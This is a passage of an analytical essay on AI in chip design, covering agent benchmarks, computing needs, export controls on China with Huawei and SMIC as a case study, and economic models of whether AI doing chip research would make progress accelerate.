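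Tests that include the physical layout are harder. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, from specification to layout, and checked timing and power after the wires were in place. Only 25.0% of the digital and 35.2% of the analog designs met the requirements. The total of 396 runs suggests that each agent tried each task twice, so the successes would be 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs. Successful agents often made large improvements. The others failed to foresee how a change at one stage would affect the next, couldn't repair faults they had correctly diagnosed, or abandoned a working version for one that didn't work.

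Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells agents for chip design, have also released a benchmark. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents deliberately made the test difficult, so the score may understate how well agents do ordinary design work. But nearly everything in a chip's design must be right before tape-out, and these results suggest that agents can't yet do the job unsupervised.

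Companies are selling the technology anyway. Synopsys plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). Investors valued Ricursive, a start-up founded by the AlphaChip team, at $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Huxiu also reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. It considers data the main obstacle for newcomers, because most real designs and the experience behind them stay inside chip companies. More computing power wouldn't give newcomers those designs or that experience.

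### The computing needs of AI design tools

AlphaChip needed little computing. Its developers reported pre-training it for 48 hours on 20 of Nvidia's Volta GPUs, then running it for up to six hours on 16 of them for each block, or up to 96 GPU-hours. TSMC made the Volta with a 12 nm process, while Google's newest TPU in 2021 used 7 nm. Google could therefore design advanced chips with help from an AI running on older ones. Goldie and colleagues objected that their critics used fewer machines, which implies that fewer or slower ones would have to run for longer, but they don't say that such machines couldn't do the work.

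PrefixRL needed far more computing power. Training it to design a 64-bit adder took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs for each GPU to run the design software that evaluated its circuits. On 100 GPUs, that is about 13 days. With GPUs half as fast, training would take about 27 days on 100 GPUs or 13 days on 200. Nvidia ran the system before the H100 existed, so it must have used GPUs from an earlier generation to design the H100's AI-made circuits.

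Language models raise a different problem because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Extra machines let a company run more agents at once, but they don't necessarily make a single agent faster. OpenAI's processor test allowed about 112,000 tokens per attempt. At the highest speeds OpenAI measured for Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, writing that much would take about 10 minutes on Nvidia's GB300 and under 3 minutes on Jalapeño. Over 1,000 attempts in a row, each building on the last, the difference would add up to five days. GPT-6.2 Astra may run at quite different speeds, and the design software that checks each attempt often takes much longer than writing it.

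Older chips can run such models if their combined memory is large enough. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on two of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, or seven H100s, with 80 gigabytes each. Based on the speed and price ratios given earlier, the same calculation would cost about 1.7 times as much on H200s as on B300s with 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, it would cost about five times as much, because the H200 can't process them any faster than 8-bit ones. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a chip could probably afford to run its design agents on either.

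The models OpenAI used to help design Jalapeño probably ran on older chips too. In 2025 the company relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, all of which used 5 nm or older processes, while Jalapeño uses 3 nm.

Training the models is much more expensive than using them, and it depends more on recent chips. AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, and if training cost five times as much, they would probably train smaller models. But chip designers share this cost with everyone else who uses the models. Few companies could justify it for chip design alone.

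### Gains that repeat

A smaller multiplier remains useful in the next chip, but it doesn't become another 15% smaller by itself. The gain repeats only if the next model finds something the last one missed. AMD and OpenAI say they did about a year's worth of engineering in less than five months, but this was the models' first attempt at those circuits. They have probably already found the easiest improvements, and a second attempt with the same model would find less.

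Some savings repeat with every new process. For example, Nvidia can reuse its overnight method of adapting gate layouts, which would be almost as useful if an older GPU took several nights to run it. But saving the same amount of work each time keeps projects shorter without making progress accelerate.

AI models can also get better at chip design without better hardware. OpenAI gave its models similar token budgets in the processor test, and the newest model still did best. Better training methods explain some of the improvement, though newer models may also use more computing per token. For now, the models are improving faster than the chips they design. Between o3-mini's first work on Jalapeño and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had several new generations of models but only one new chip of its own.

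Jalapeño doesn't complete the feedback loop either. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI didn't design it to train new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. A cheaper way to run models could free money and other chips for training, but that feedback is slower and less direct. AI can also speed up existing chips through better software, without new chips having to be made. For selected parts of a language model, programs written by OpenAI's models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%.

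The effect on the length of a project could be larger. Suppose AI sped up all the engineers' work in the invented 80-week project by a factor of 2.4, the speedup AMD and OpenAI claim for their own work. The engineers' 60 weeks would become 25, and the whole project would take 45. That is optimistic, because improving a few circuits is easier to automate than agreeing on a specification or finding out why a chip failed. Chen expects even shorter projects, with many advanced chips taking only six to nine months. Factory work can take up to four months, which would leave as little as two months of a six-month project for everything else.

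Reducing engineering time would also make faster computers more valuable. Doubling computer speed would still save 4 weeks, but that is 9% of the 45-week version instead of 5% of the original. It would also save some of the time the AI spends working.

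## Chip development in China under export controls

In 2008 Yudkowsky could only guess how Intel would have fared with ten-year-old computers. Since 2019, the United States and its allies have created a rough test of this by restricting what Chinese chip companies can buy, including the newest chips. This is a natural experiment, meaning that a change made for reasons other than research affects some companies but not similar ones. But the same governments also cut off China's access to factories, machines and software, so a delay there could have several causes.

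### What Chinese companies lost

Chinese factories have no EUV lithography machines. The Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting one in 2019, and in mid-2026 SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, was still printing its finest patterns with older machines that use deep-ultraviolet light.

Huawei designs phone processors, server processors and AI chips, and in 2020 it lost access to the foreign factories that made them. Before that, it was one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use the 5 nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The United States then extended its rules to foreign factories that use American technology, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in late 2020.

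In 2022 the US government also restricted design software for advanced chips, but not for older types. In 2025 it imposed much broader limits on software from Synopsys, Cadence and others. It withdrew them within two months under a trade agreement involving rare earths, though Huawei stayed cut off because it is on a US trade blacklist. The 2025 limits were too short to show an effect, since a leading-edge chip takes 18 months or more to develop. Had they lasted longer, they could have been a fairly clean experiment, because they took away software and little else.

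The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened the controls since, with some reversals. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres, but a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

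A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, shared among all of a data centre's Chinese customers. That is little computing power for training a large language model but ample for most chip design. Training Nvidia's PrefixRL, which designs adders, took 32,000 GPU-hours, which 700 GPUs could supply in less than two days. The rule also targets AI chips, while most verification still runs on general-purpose processors.

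### Huawei's phone processors

The effect of losing access to TSMC is clearest in Huawei's Kirin phone processors. The table lists the main ones since 2020. N+2 and N+3 are SMIC's second and third processes in the 7 nm class.

| Processor | Year | Manufacturing process | Top clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | 2020 | TSMC 5 nm | 3.13 GHz |
| Kirin 9000S | 2023 | SMIC N+2 | 2.6 GHz |
| Kirin 9020 | 2024 | SMIC N+2 | 2.5 GHz |
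| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | SMIC N+3 | 2.75 GHz |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | SMIC N+3, probably with a memory layer in N+2 | 3.1 GHz |

For almost three years Huawei had no new flagship processor of its own and bought Qualcomm's, which the controls limited to 4G. When Huawei began releasing its own flagship processors again, it had to use a coarser manufacturing process than in 2020, and the clock speed took six years to recover.

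Other parts of the design improved in the meantime. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030 Pro and found that its medium-sized cores did 17% more integer work per clock cycle than those of the Kirin 9020, and its smallest cores did 14% more. A finer process doesn't by itself make a core do more per cycle, so these gains came from better design. The graphics processor became at least 70% faster, mostly because the denser process left room for 50% more cores.

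The chip is still well behind its competitors. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its overall performance matches that of Android flagships from three years earlier. Apple's small, low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's largest core while using 1 watt to the Huawei core's 4.5, which makes it over five times as efficient (1.2 × 4.5 = 5.4).

### SMIC's progress with older machines

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by mid-2022, about four years after TSMC. By the end of 2025 it had reached its N+3 process, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on a standard mix of logic circuits. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV, has 107.7 million.

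Ahmad and Wagner worked out from cross-sections of the chip how SMIC probably forms the thin silicon fins of its transistors. The lithography machine prints lines 128 nm apart. Engineers coat both sides of each line with a film and then remove the line itself, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating this gives four lines for each original, 32 nm apart. SMIC uses the same method for the finest wires and saves more space by packing the parts of each gate closer together. Each extra mask and step adds another chance to misalign the pattern.

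N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Its finest wires are closer together than those on Intel's newest laptop processors, but this widely reported comparison is misleading because density also depends on other dimensions.

Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC made its standard gate layouts 9.5% shorter and the spacing between gates 9.5% narrower. Together, these changes raise density by about 22% (1 / 0.905² = 1.22). The first phones with each process came out two years apart, so density grew by roughly 10% a year. That nearly matches TSMC, whose logic density grew by about 12% a year between 5 nm and 2 nm. But SMIC was reaching densities that TSMC had reached years before, when progress was faster.

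For Huawei, the controls undid more than five years of transistor shrinking. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process, N+4, could match TSMC's 5 nm at 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2025 flagship used SMIC's N+3, which is 18% below that density, so its logic was less dense than that of the 2020 flagship, which used TSMC's 5 nm. Over the same years, TSMC's other customers gained access to logic almost twice as dense. Fortune (2026) reports that He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, said its progress through shrinking levelled off six years ago, after the controls began.

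The share of SMIC's chips that work isn't known. The Tom's Hardware article *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* lists lower yields among the risks of printing without EUV, but gives no figure. N+4 would probably take longer and cost more than N+3 did, because SMIC would have to use the fourfold method on more layers.

A Chinese EUV machine would ease the problem, and Huawei's plans may depend on one. The company's density target rises from 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 295 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner think this increase implies a third layer of circuits, some use of EUV, or much more aggressive use of the older machines.

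Patterns as fine as SMIC's need a great deal of computational lithography, so the company must have had enough computers for it, whether or not they were the newest.

### Stacking two chips instead of shrinking one

Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which appeared in September 2026, improved on its predecessor without a finer process. It consists of two stacked dies. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that designers should aim to shorten the time signals take to travel, since shrinking transistors brings ever smaller gains and a leading-edge design can cost more than a billion dollars. Huawei's main method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers and connects them with very short vertical wires, which can replace long horizontal ones.

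Huawei reports that, at equal performance, the largest core in its new Kirin 9050 Pro chip uses 41% less power than its predecessor's and the graphics part 58% less, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Huawei also says the chip makes its flagship phones 42% faster, according to Li and Ma's *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Independent testing supports at least part of this, and Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, calls the results impressive.

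Huawei says density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, about as much as shrinking transistors had achieved in the previous three years. These numbers use a different measure from Ahmad and Wagner's 113.4 million, and the 238 million figure appears to be the number of transistors in both stacked dies divided by the area of one. Using the area of both dies gives 119 million, which is 23% less than the earlier 155 million. The two dies have a total area of 241 square millimetres, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei therefore gets a better chip by using about 70% more silicon, which is a drawback for a company short of factory capacity.

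Huawei may also have folded less logic than the name LogicFolding suggests. Teardowns show that the lower die is mostly memory and input-output circuits, according to Downing (2026), *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. AMD already stacks memory on its processors in a similar way. Still, Qualcomm's reported decision to license Huawei's patents suggests the idea has some value outside China.

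Equipment controls shaped even this design. The most flexible way to stack chips is to test the dies first and bond only the good ones to a wafer, but the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict the machines this requires. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei instead chose to bond whole wafers, using machines that are easier to get, from Austrian or Chinese suppliers. Whole-wafer bonding requires dies of equal size, as the Kirin's are, and it can bond a good die to a bad one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 64% of the stacks would (0.8 × 0.8). Huawei has used the chip only in expensive phones, and 凤凰网 suggests that the yield of finished stacks may still be low.

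### Finished designs waiting for factories

Huawei's design teams appear to be well ahead of its factories. In July 2026, He Tingbo published a second paper, reporting the status of the next few Kirin processors. The 2027 model had taped out, and the 2028 and 2029 models were in the last stages of verification. Huawei expects their clock speeds to rise from 3.39 GHz in 2027 to 4.0 GHz in 2029.

If the account is accurate, Huawei had nearly finished designing a processor three years before it planned to sell it. A company severely short of computers would be unlikely to be this far along so early, since verification is the largest part of the work. But Huawei has an interest in sounding confident, and the design may change when SMIC's process does.

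At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei also brought forward its Ascend 960 AI chip. The version for training AI models is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and a second version is due in the third quarter, one quarter early. Huawei claims that each is about twice as fast as its predecessor, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site Открытые системы. The Ascend 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, and the first Ascend with stacked logic in about 2030.

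If Huawei doubled its chips' performance every year, it would improve faster than Nvidia, whose 16-bit speed doubled about every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025. A single generation can't establish that trend, and Huawei is starting from a lower level. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still places Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's best.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same conference that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Its designs are early and its deliveries are late, which suggests that manufacturing is the bottleneck. Huawei has also announced a way to link up to a million processors, so it is trying to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chinese chip designers who need AI computing could do the same, but they would use more electricity.

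### Design software made in China

Huawei released four generations of phone processors made on SMIC's processes while cut off from the main American design software. It had its own design tools before the Kirin 9030, and Chinese suppliers have since begun adapting theirs to stacked chips. Empyrean, a major Chinese software company, has released Argus, which checks the layouts of stacked chips. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype that arranges circuits across several layers at once. Analysts quoted in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) still expect Chinese software to take a long time to break the dominance of its US rivals, and Ahmad and Wagner say that a prototype is far from fully replacing Synopsys or Cadence.

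Weaker design software may have made the Kirin 9030 slower. TSMC offers designers of N6 chips two sets of standard gate layouts, one compact and one fast. Designers use the fast gates mainly on the critical paths that limit clock speed. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found only a compact set, even in the largest core. They attribute this to SMIC's small number of customers and to China's more limited design tools. If they are right, the chip lost some speed because Huawei's designers lacked software and ready-made gates, which newer computers alone would not have provided.

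### How much the comparison proves

SMIC had a working 7 nm process about four years after TSMC. In mid-2026, about six years after TSMC began volume production at 5 nm, SMIC still had no process as dense, so its lag had grown by at least two years. Huawei's finished chips did better over roughly the same period. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the Kirin 9050 Pro is three years behind Apple's phone chips, and that the previous generation was four years behind. This is good evidence that design and packaging partly made up for weaker manufacturing, and that manufacturing equipment limited Huawei more than its designers' computers did.

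The designers were also behind. The Kirin 9030 Pro's largest core does about as much work per clock cycle as one that Arm designed in 2021, and Apple's best core of 2020 does 35% more per cycle. Some of this gap is due to the factories, since Apple's cores are wider and have larger memories, which take more transistors. Nobody has measured how much of the rest is due to experience, software or computing.

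The controls were also much weaker in practice than on paper. Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad. The new US rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because of the risk that buyers there divert chips to China. Huawei still gets some foreign parts. The Kirin 9030 Pro that Ahmad and Wagner examined came with a type of Samsung memory that went into volume production in 2022, so it can't have come from stocks Huawei built up before it lost access to TSMC. Companies may have stockpiled other parts and machines.

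The Chinese government meanwhile spent heavily to replace what companies had lost. A state investment fund helped Chinese firms develop the bonding machines that Huawei needs, and the government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker. Without this support, the controls would presumably have done more damage.

SMIC also had an easier task than the companies it followed, because it knew that 7 nm chips were possible and roughly how others had made them. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions a widely held view that N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's process. For N+4, SMIC could reduce the spacing between gates to 54 nm, which Intel has already done without EUV. A company at the frontier has no such examples to follow and might need far more simulation, so China's ability to catch up using older computers would not prove that TSMC could develop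 its next process with them.

Leaks, subsidies and the chance to imitate all make the loss of the newest chips look less harmful than it would be for an isolated company at the frontier. The loss of access to TSMC and EUV makes it look more harmful, because that slowed Huawei in ways unrelated to its designers' computers.

A bottleneck in the factories can also hide delays in design. Suppose a shortage of new chips made a design take 24 months instead of 20, but SMIC's process wasn't ready for 30 months. The chip would go on sale at the same time either way, so outsiders wouldn't see the delay. The Chinese evidence therefore shows that computers were not the tightest limit, but it can't show that designers had all the computing they could use.

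None of the analysts and engineers quoted here describes a Chinese design team that fell behind because it lacked the newest chips. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the Kirin's weaknesses to its manufacturing process and the design of its cores. The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies seldom publicise such delays and outsiders would struggle to detect one without records like those Intel publishes.

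The processors that do most design work are unlikely to have had a large effect. A typical Intel core from 2014 did 84% as much design work as one from 2024, so Chinese engineers could have used older servers at a higher cost. Xiaomi is a useful comparison because it works in China but could still use TSMC. In May 2025 it introduced a phone processor made with TSMC's 3 nm process, but the chip used Arm's ready-made cores, so Xiaomi had less to design than Huawei.

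The restrictions on AI chips may matter more as AI takes over more of the design work. Data centres that already exceed the new limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can't have affected any chip now on sale. If Chinese designs start to fall behind in the next few years while SMIC's processes keep improving, a shortage of AI computing will be a more plausible explanation than it is now.

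## Models of the feedback from better chips to chip research

A shortage of AI computing would slow Chinese chip designers only to the extent that their research depends on that computing. The law of motion for diminishing returns can also describe this dependence if we split research input into people and computing. The resulting model quantifies the 2008 argument about Intel, gives the condition under which better chips would make progress accelerate, and shows what changes when AI does the engineers' work.

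### Adding computing to the law of motion

Let *L* be the number of people doing research and *C* the computing they use. Research input is then

*I* = *L*^(1−*s*) · *C*^*s*

where *s* is the computing share. If *s* is 0.1, doubling the computing raises research input by 7% (2^0.1 = 1.07). With this input, the law of motion becomes

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *L*^((1−*s*)*λ*) · *C*^(*sλ*) · *A*^(−*β*)

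Here *A* is price-performance. If the industry spends a constant amount on computing, the computing it gets for its money rises in proportion to *A*. That means *A* can stand in for *C*, with the amount spent absorbed into the constant *θ*:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *L*^((1−*s*)*λ*) · *A*^(*sλ*−*β*)

Better chips now speed up research by making computing cheaper, but they also slow it down by using up the easier improvements. The first effect is stronger if *sλ* is greater than *β* or, since *r* is *λ*/*β*, if *s*·*r* is greater than 1.

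If *s*·*r* is below 1, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, but a steadily growing number produces steady growth:

growth rate of *A* = (growth rate of *L*) · *r*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*·*r*)

Dividing by 1 − *s*·*r* accounts for the feedback. If *s*·*r* is 0.5, chips improve twice as fast as they would if the industry's computing power never grew. If *s*·*r* is above 1, growth accelerates even if the number of researchers stays constant.

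### What the model implies about old computers

The following figures are illustrative and assume that *λ* is 1. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Intel's engineers have a hundredth of their usual computing power, so the growth rate falls by a factor of 100^*s*. An 18-month doubling then takes 28.5 months if the computing share *s* is 0.1, and about 19 months, which was Yudkowsky's own guess, if *s* is about 0.01. He thought it "way off base" that computers from the future would bring a doubling every 1.8 months, a pace that would require a share of 0.5.

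In a permanent freeze, the industry keeps the same computing capacity forever. Suppose chips improved by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.7%, as in Bloom and colleagues' data, and computing also grew by 35%. (Intel's design computing grew by about 30% a year from 2009 to 2024.) Counting computing as an input lowers *r*. The table shows the corrected *r* and the effect of a permanent freeze.

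| Computing share, *s* | Corrected *r* | *s*·*r* | Long-run growth after a freeze | Improvement in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 35% | 33-fold |
| 0.02 | 4.8 | 0.10 | 32% | 30-fold |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 22% | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 6% | 8-fold |

Growth falls gradually because old computers do the most harm once the problems have become much harder. With a share of 0.1, growth takes about eight years to complete half of its fall from 35% to 22%.

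The third column is also the fraction of the growth in research input that came from better computers. It must be below 1 as long as the number of researchers was growing too. With a computing share of 0.25, for example, the usual *r* of 5 would be corrected to only 2.5, so combining the uncorrected 5 with that share would wrongly imply that chip progress should already have been accelerating. For progress to accelerate in this model, something has to change, such as computers taking over work that people used to do. If *r* stayed at 3.7, the computing share would have to rise from 0.1 to more than 0.27.

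In this model, a company that divides its money sensibly spends a fraction *s* of its research budget on computing, so its budget gives a rough idea of *s*. Intel's entire IT budget in 2024 equalled about 7% of its research spending, so its share was probably no higher than 0.07. At that value, a freeze would eventually lower growth to 25% a year. This estimate leaves out Tim Tyler's point that Intel also benefits from the computers its suppliers use.

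### When computing cannot replace people

The formula assumes that people can always make up for missing computers. With a share of 0.1, a company that lost 99% of its computing could keep its pace by hiring two-thirds more researchers. That isn't believable for work that requires simulating individual atoms, which no number of engineers could do by hand. Unlimited computing also couldn't replace all the engineers and test wafers.

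*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research with stronger bottlenecks. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who developed the law of motion.) In this model, research consists of tasks that must all be done, and in the paper's main examples progress depends on the harmonic average of how much gets done on each. If two equally important tasks both start at a speed of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, their harmonic average rises only to 2.

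A company in this model moves money to whichever task is holding it up. If a dollar buys *k* times as much computing as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/√*k*)²

where *s* is computing's share of the budget before the change. For small changes, this gives nearly the same answer as the first formula. The table compares the two for large changes, again starting from an 18-month doubling.

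| Model | Computing share | 100 times less computing per dollar | 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can replace computing | 0.01 | 18.8 months | 17.2 months |
| Strong bottlenecks | 0.01 | 21.4 months | 17.7 months |
| People can replace computing | 0.1 | 28.5 months | 11.4 months |
| Strong bottlenecks | 0.1 | 65 months | 14.9 months |

Bottlenecks make old computers more harmful to research and future computers less useful. With a share of 0.1, the company with old computers would eventually spend more than half its research budget on them and still take over five years per doubling. This fits both a chip designer's claim to Yudkowsky that 1998 hardware would be crippling and Yudkowsky's own view that computers from 2018 would hardly help.

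Jones gives similar examples. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI could improve only half of them, the factor would be 1.44. Intel's computing and design software together made up at most a sixth of its research spending, which also gives a factor of 1.44. Jones adds that the long-run effect on Moore's law would be smaller than the initial effect, because faster research uses up the easier improvements.

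The evidence for bottlenecks this strong is indirect. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study found something close to the harmonic average in the typical field, but it examined how people on a team complement each other, not machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast.

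*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a more optimistic result for AI research. Using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, it finds in its main model that computing and labour substitute easily for each other. That result could reverse if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. The equivalent in chip research is test wafers, which engineers clearly can't do without, so Jones's model is probably more accurate there.

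Bottlenecks also weaken the feedback over time. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on computing would spend only about 1% on it after a hundredfold improvement in computing, because most of its money would go to the people and experiments that still limited its progress. So *s*·*r* would shrink towards zero unless computers took on new tasks.

Jones finds that the number of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. With infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of human research tasks would speed up research by a factor of 4, and automating 90% would speed it up by a factor of 225. A tenfold speedup would need AI to do at least half of what human researchers do now.

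### Researchers who run on chips

Yudkowsky had contrasted Intel's engineers with researchers who run as software on their own chips, and he calculates the effect in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers who are programs would also take 18 months for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 36 months, by which time computers would be infinitely fast.

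He also writes this as an equation. Let *y* be the time the researchers experience, and suppose computer speed grows as e^*y*. For human researchers, *y* is simply calendar time. Researchers on chips experience time at a rate set by the speed of their computers, so

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*c* − *t*), where *c* depends on the starting point. Computer speed is therefore 1/(*c* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *c*. If speed initially grows at a rate that would double it in 18 months, this takes 26 months. That is shorter than 36 months because the researchers in this equation speed up continuously instead of once per generation.

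Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had published a similar model in 1999. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), he considered the assumptions that led to infinity too optimistic. Yudkowsky didn't believe the 36-month figure either, but he thought the calculation hinted that research would go much faster if researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking.

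The idea came up in a 2001 conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart of Moore's law showed $1,000 computers matching a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder as fast as the minds got better at it. Kurzweil was answering off the cuff, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and may have changed his mind since.

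Kurzweil's suggestion is the special case of the law of motion in which *r* is exactly 1. When AI does all the research, *s* is 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take in that case for different values of *r*.

| Returns to research, *r* | Successive doublings, in months | Total until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns (Yudkowsky) | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 … | 36 months |
| 5 | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 … | 42 months |
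| 2 | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 … | 61 months |
| 1 (Kurzweil) | 18, 18, 18, 18 … | Never |
| 0.5 | 18, 36, 72, 144 … | Never |

Diminishing returns of the size seen in chip research would delay Yudkowsky's infinity by only six months. He argued that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent the acceleration would also have prevented the progress human engineers made. The model supports him, because if *r* had been below 1, chips would have improved more slowly than research effort grew, but they improved about five times as fast. However, the table also assumes that research is entirely thinking.

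No real quantity becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the exact date at which a quantity in such models does, and notes that this date can be read as the point where the model breaks down rather than as a prediction.

### Fast minds with slow hands

Yudkowsky also considers the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast hands and sensors. Researchers who thought a million times as fast as people would experience a year in 31 seconds, so the wait for a robot arm to finish an experiment would feel very long. In his example, doubling astronomers' thinking speed would not help them, because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

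He replies that most laboratories aren't in this position. Many close overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that the bottleneck is people rather than equipment. By contrast, nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle at night. If slow equipment became the obstacle, companies would invest in faster equipment. He concedes that new instruments take much longer to build than new software, so physical work might still slow down a rapidly improving AI.

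Leading chip factories run day and night, so by Yudkowsky's own test they resemble the accelerator more than the laboratory. Suppose a new manufacturing process takes 24 months to develop, with 16 spent processing wafers for eight learning cycles and the other 8 spent thinking. If each new generation of chips doubled the speed of the thinking but not of the factory, successive processes would take 24, 20, 18 and 17 months, and never less than 16. Progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast unless AI also changed the factory work.

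At 17, Yudkowsky used to ask people what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. By 2013 he thought this loop mattered less, and he expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms and from spreading to existing computers than from waiting for new chips.

### The optimistic reading of the 18-fold figure

In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman points out that computing per dollar rose about a million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. Others cite the rise in effort as proof of diminishing returns, but Shulman argues that if that computing had run AIs able to replace scientists and engineers, finding 18 times as many researchers would have been trivial.

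This argument applies the usual *r* of four or five to research done by AIs. If AIs did the research, each doubling of computing would double the workforce, but the next doubling would need only slightly more work, so each doubling would come faster than the last. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper quotes an earlier version of this point, that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people, as it presumably would if its staff had needed to grow as fast as its chips improved.

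Shulman has a caveat, which is that any input AIs can't supply would eventually become a bottleneck. The research effort behind the 18-fold figure includes such inputs, because it counts all research spending, including test wafers and equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, try to correct for this in a research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They go through four steps:

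- Tom Davidson's earlier work put *r* at about 5, counting all research inputs.
- They assume that thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which leaves about 3.
- Better chips also allow larger and more capable AI models, which might double the figure to 6.
- Returns fall as the easier improvements run out, so they settle on about 4, and somewhat less if chips are near the limits of current technology.

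The second step fits the model above. If AIs did all the thinking, they would run on chips, so the computing share would rise from less than 0.1 to 0.6, and *s*·*r* would be 3. Any value above 1 means acceleration, so this estimate could be nearly three times too high without changing the conclusion.

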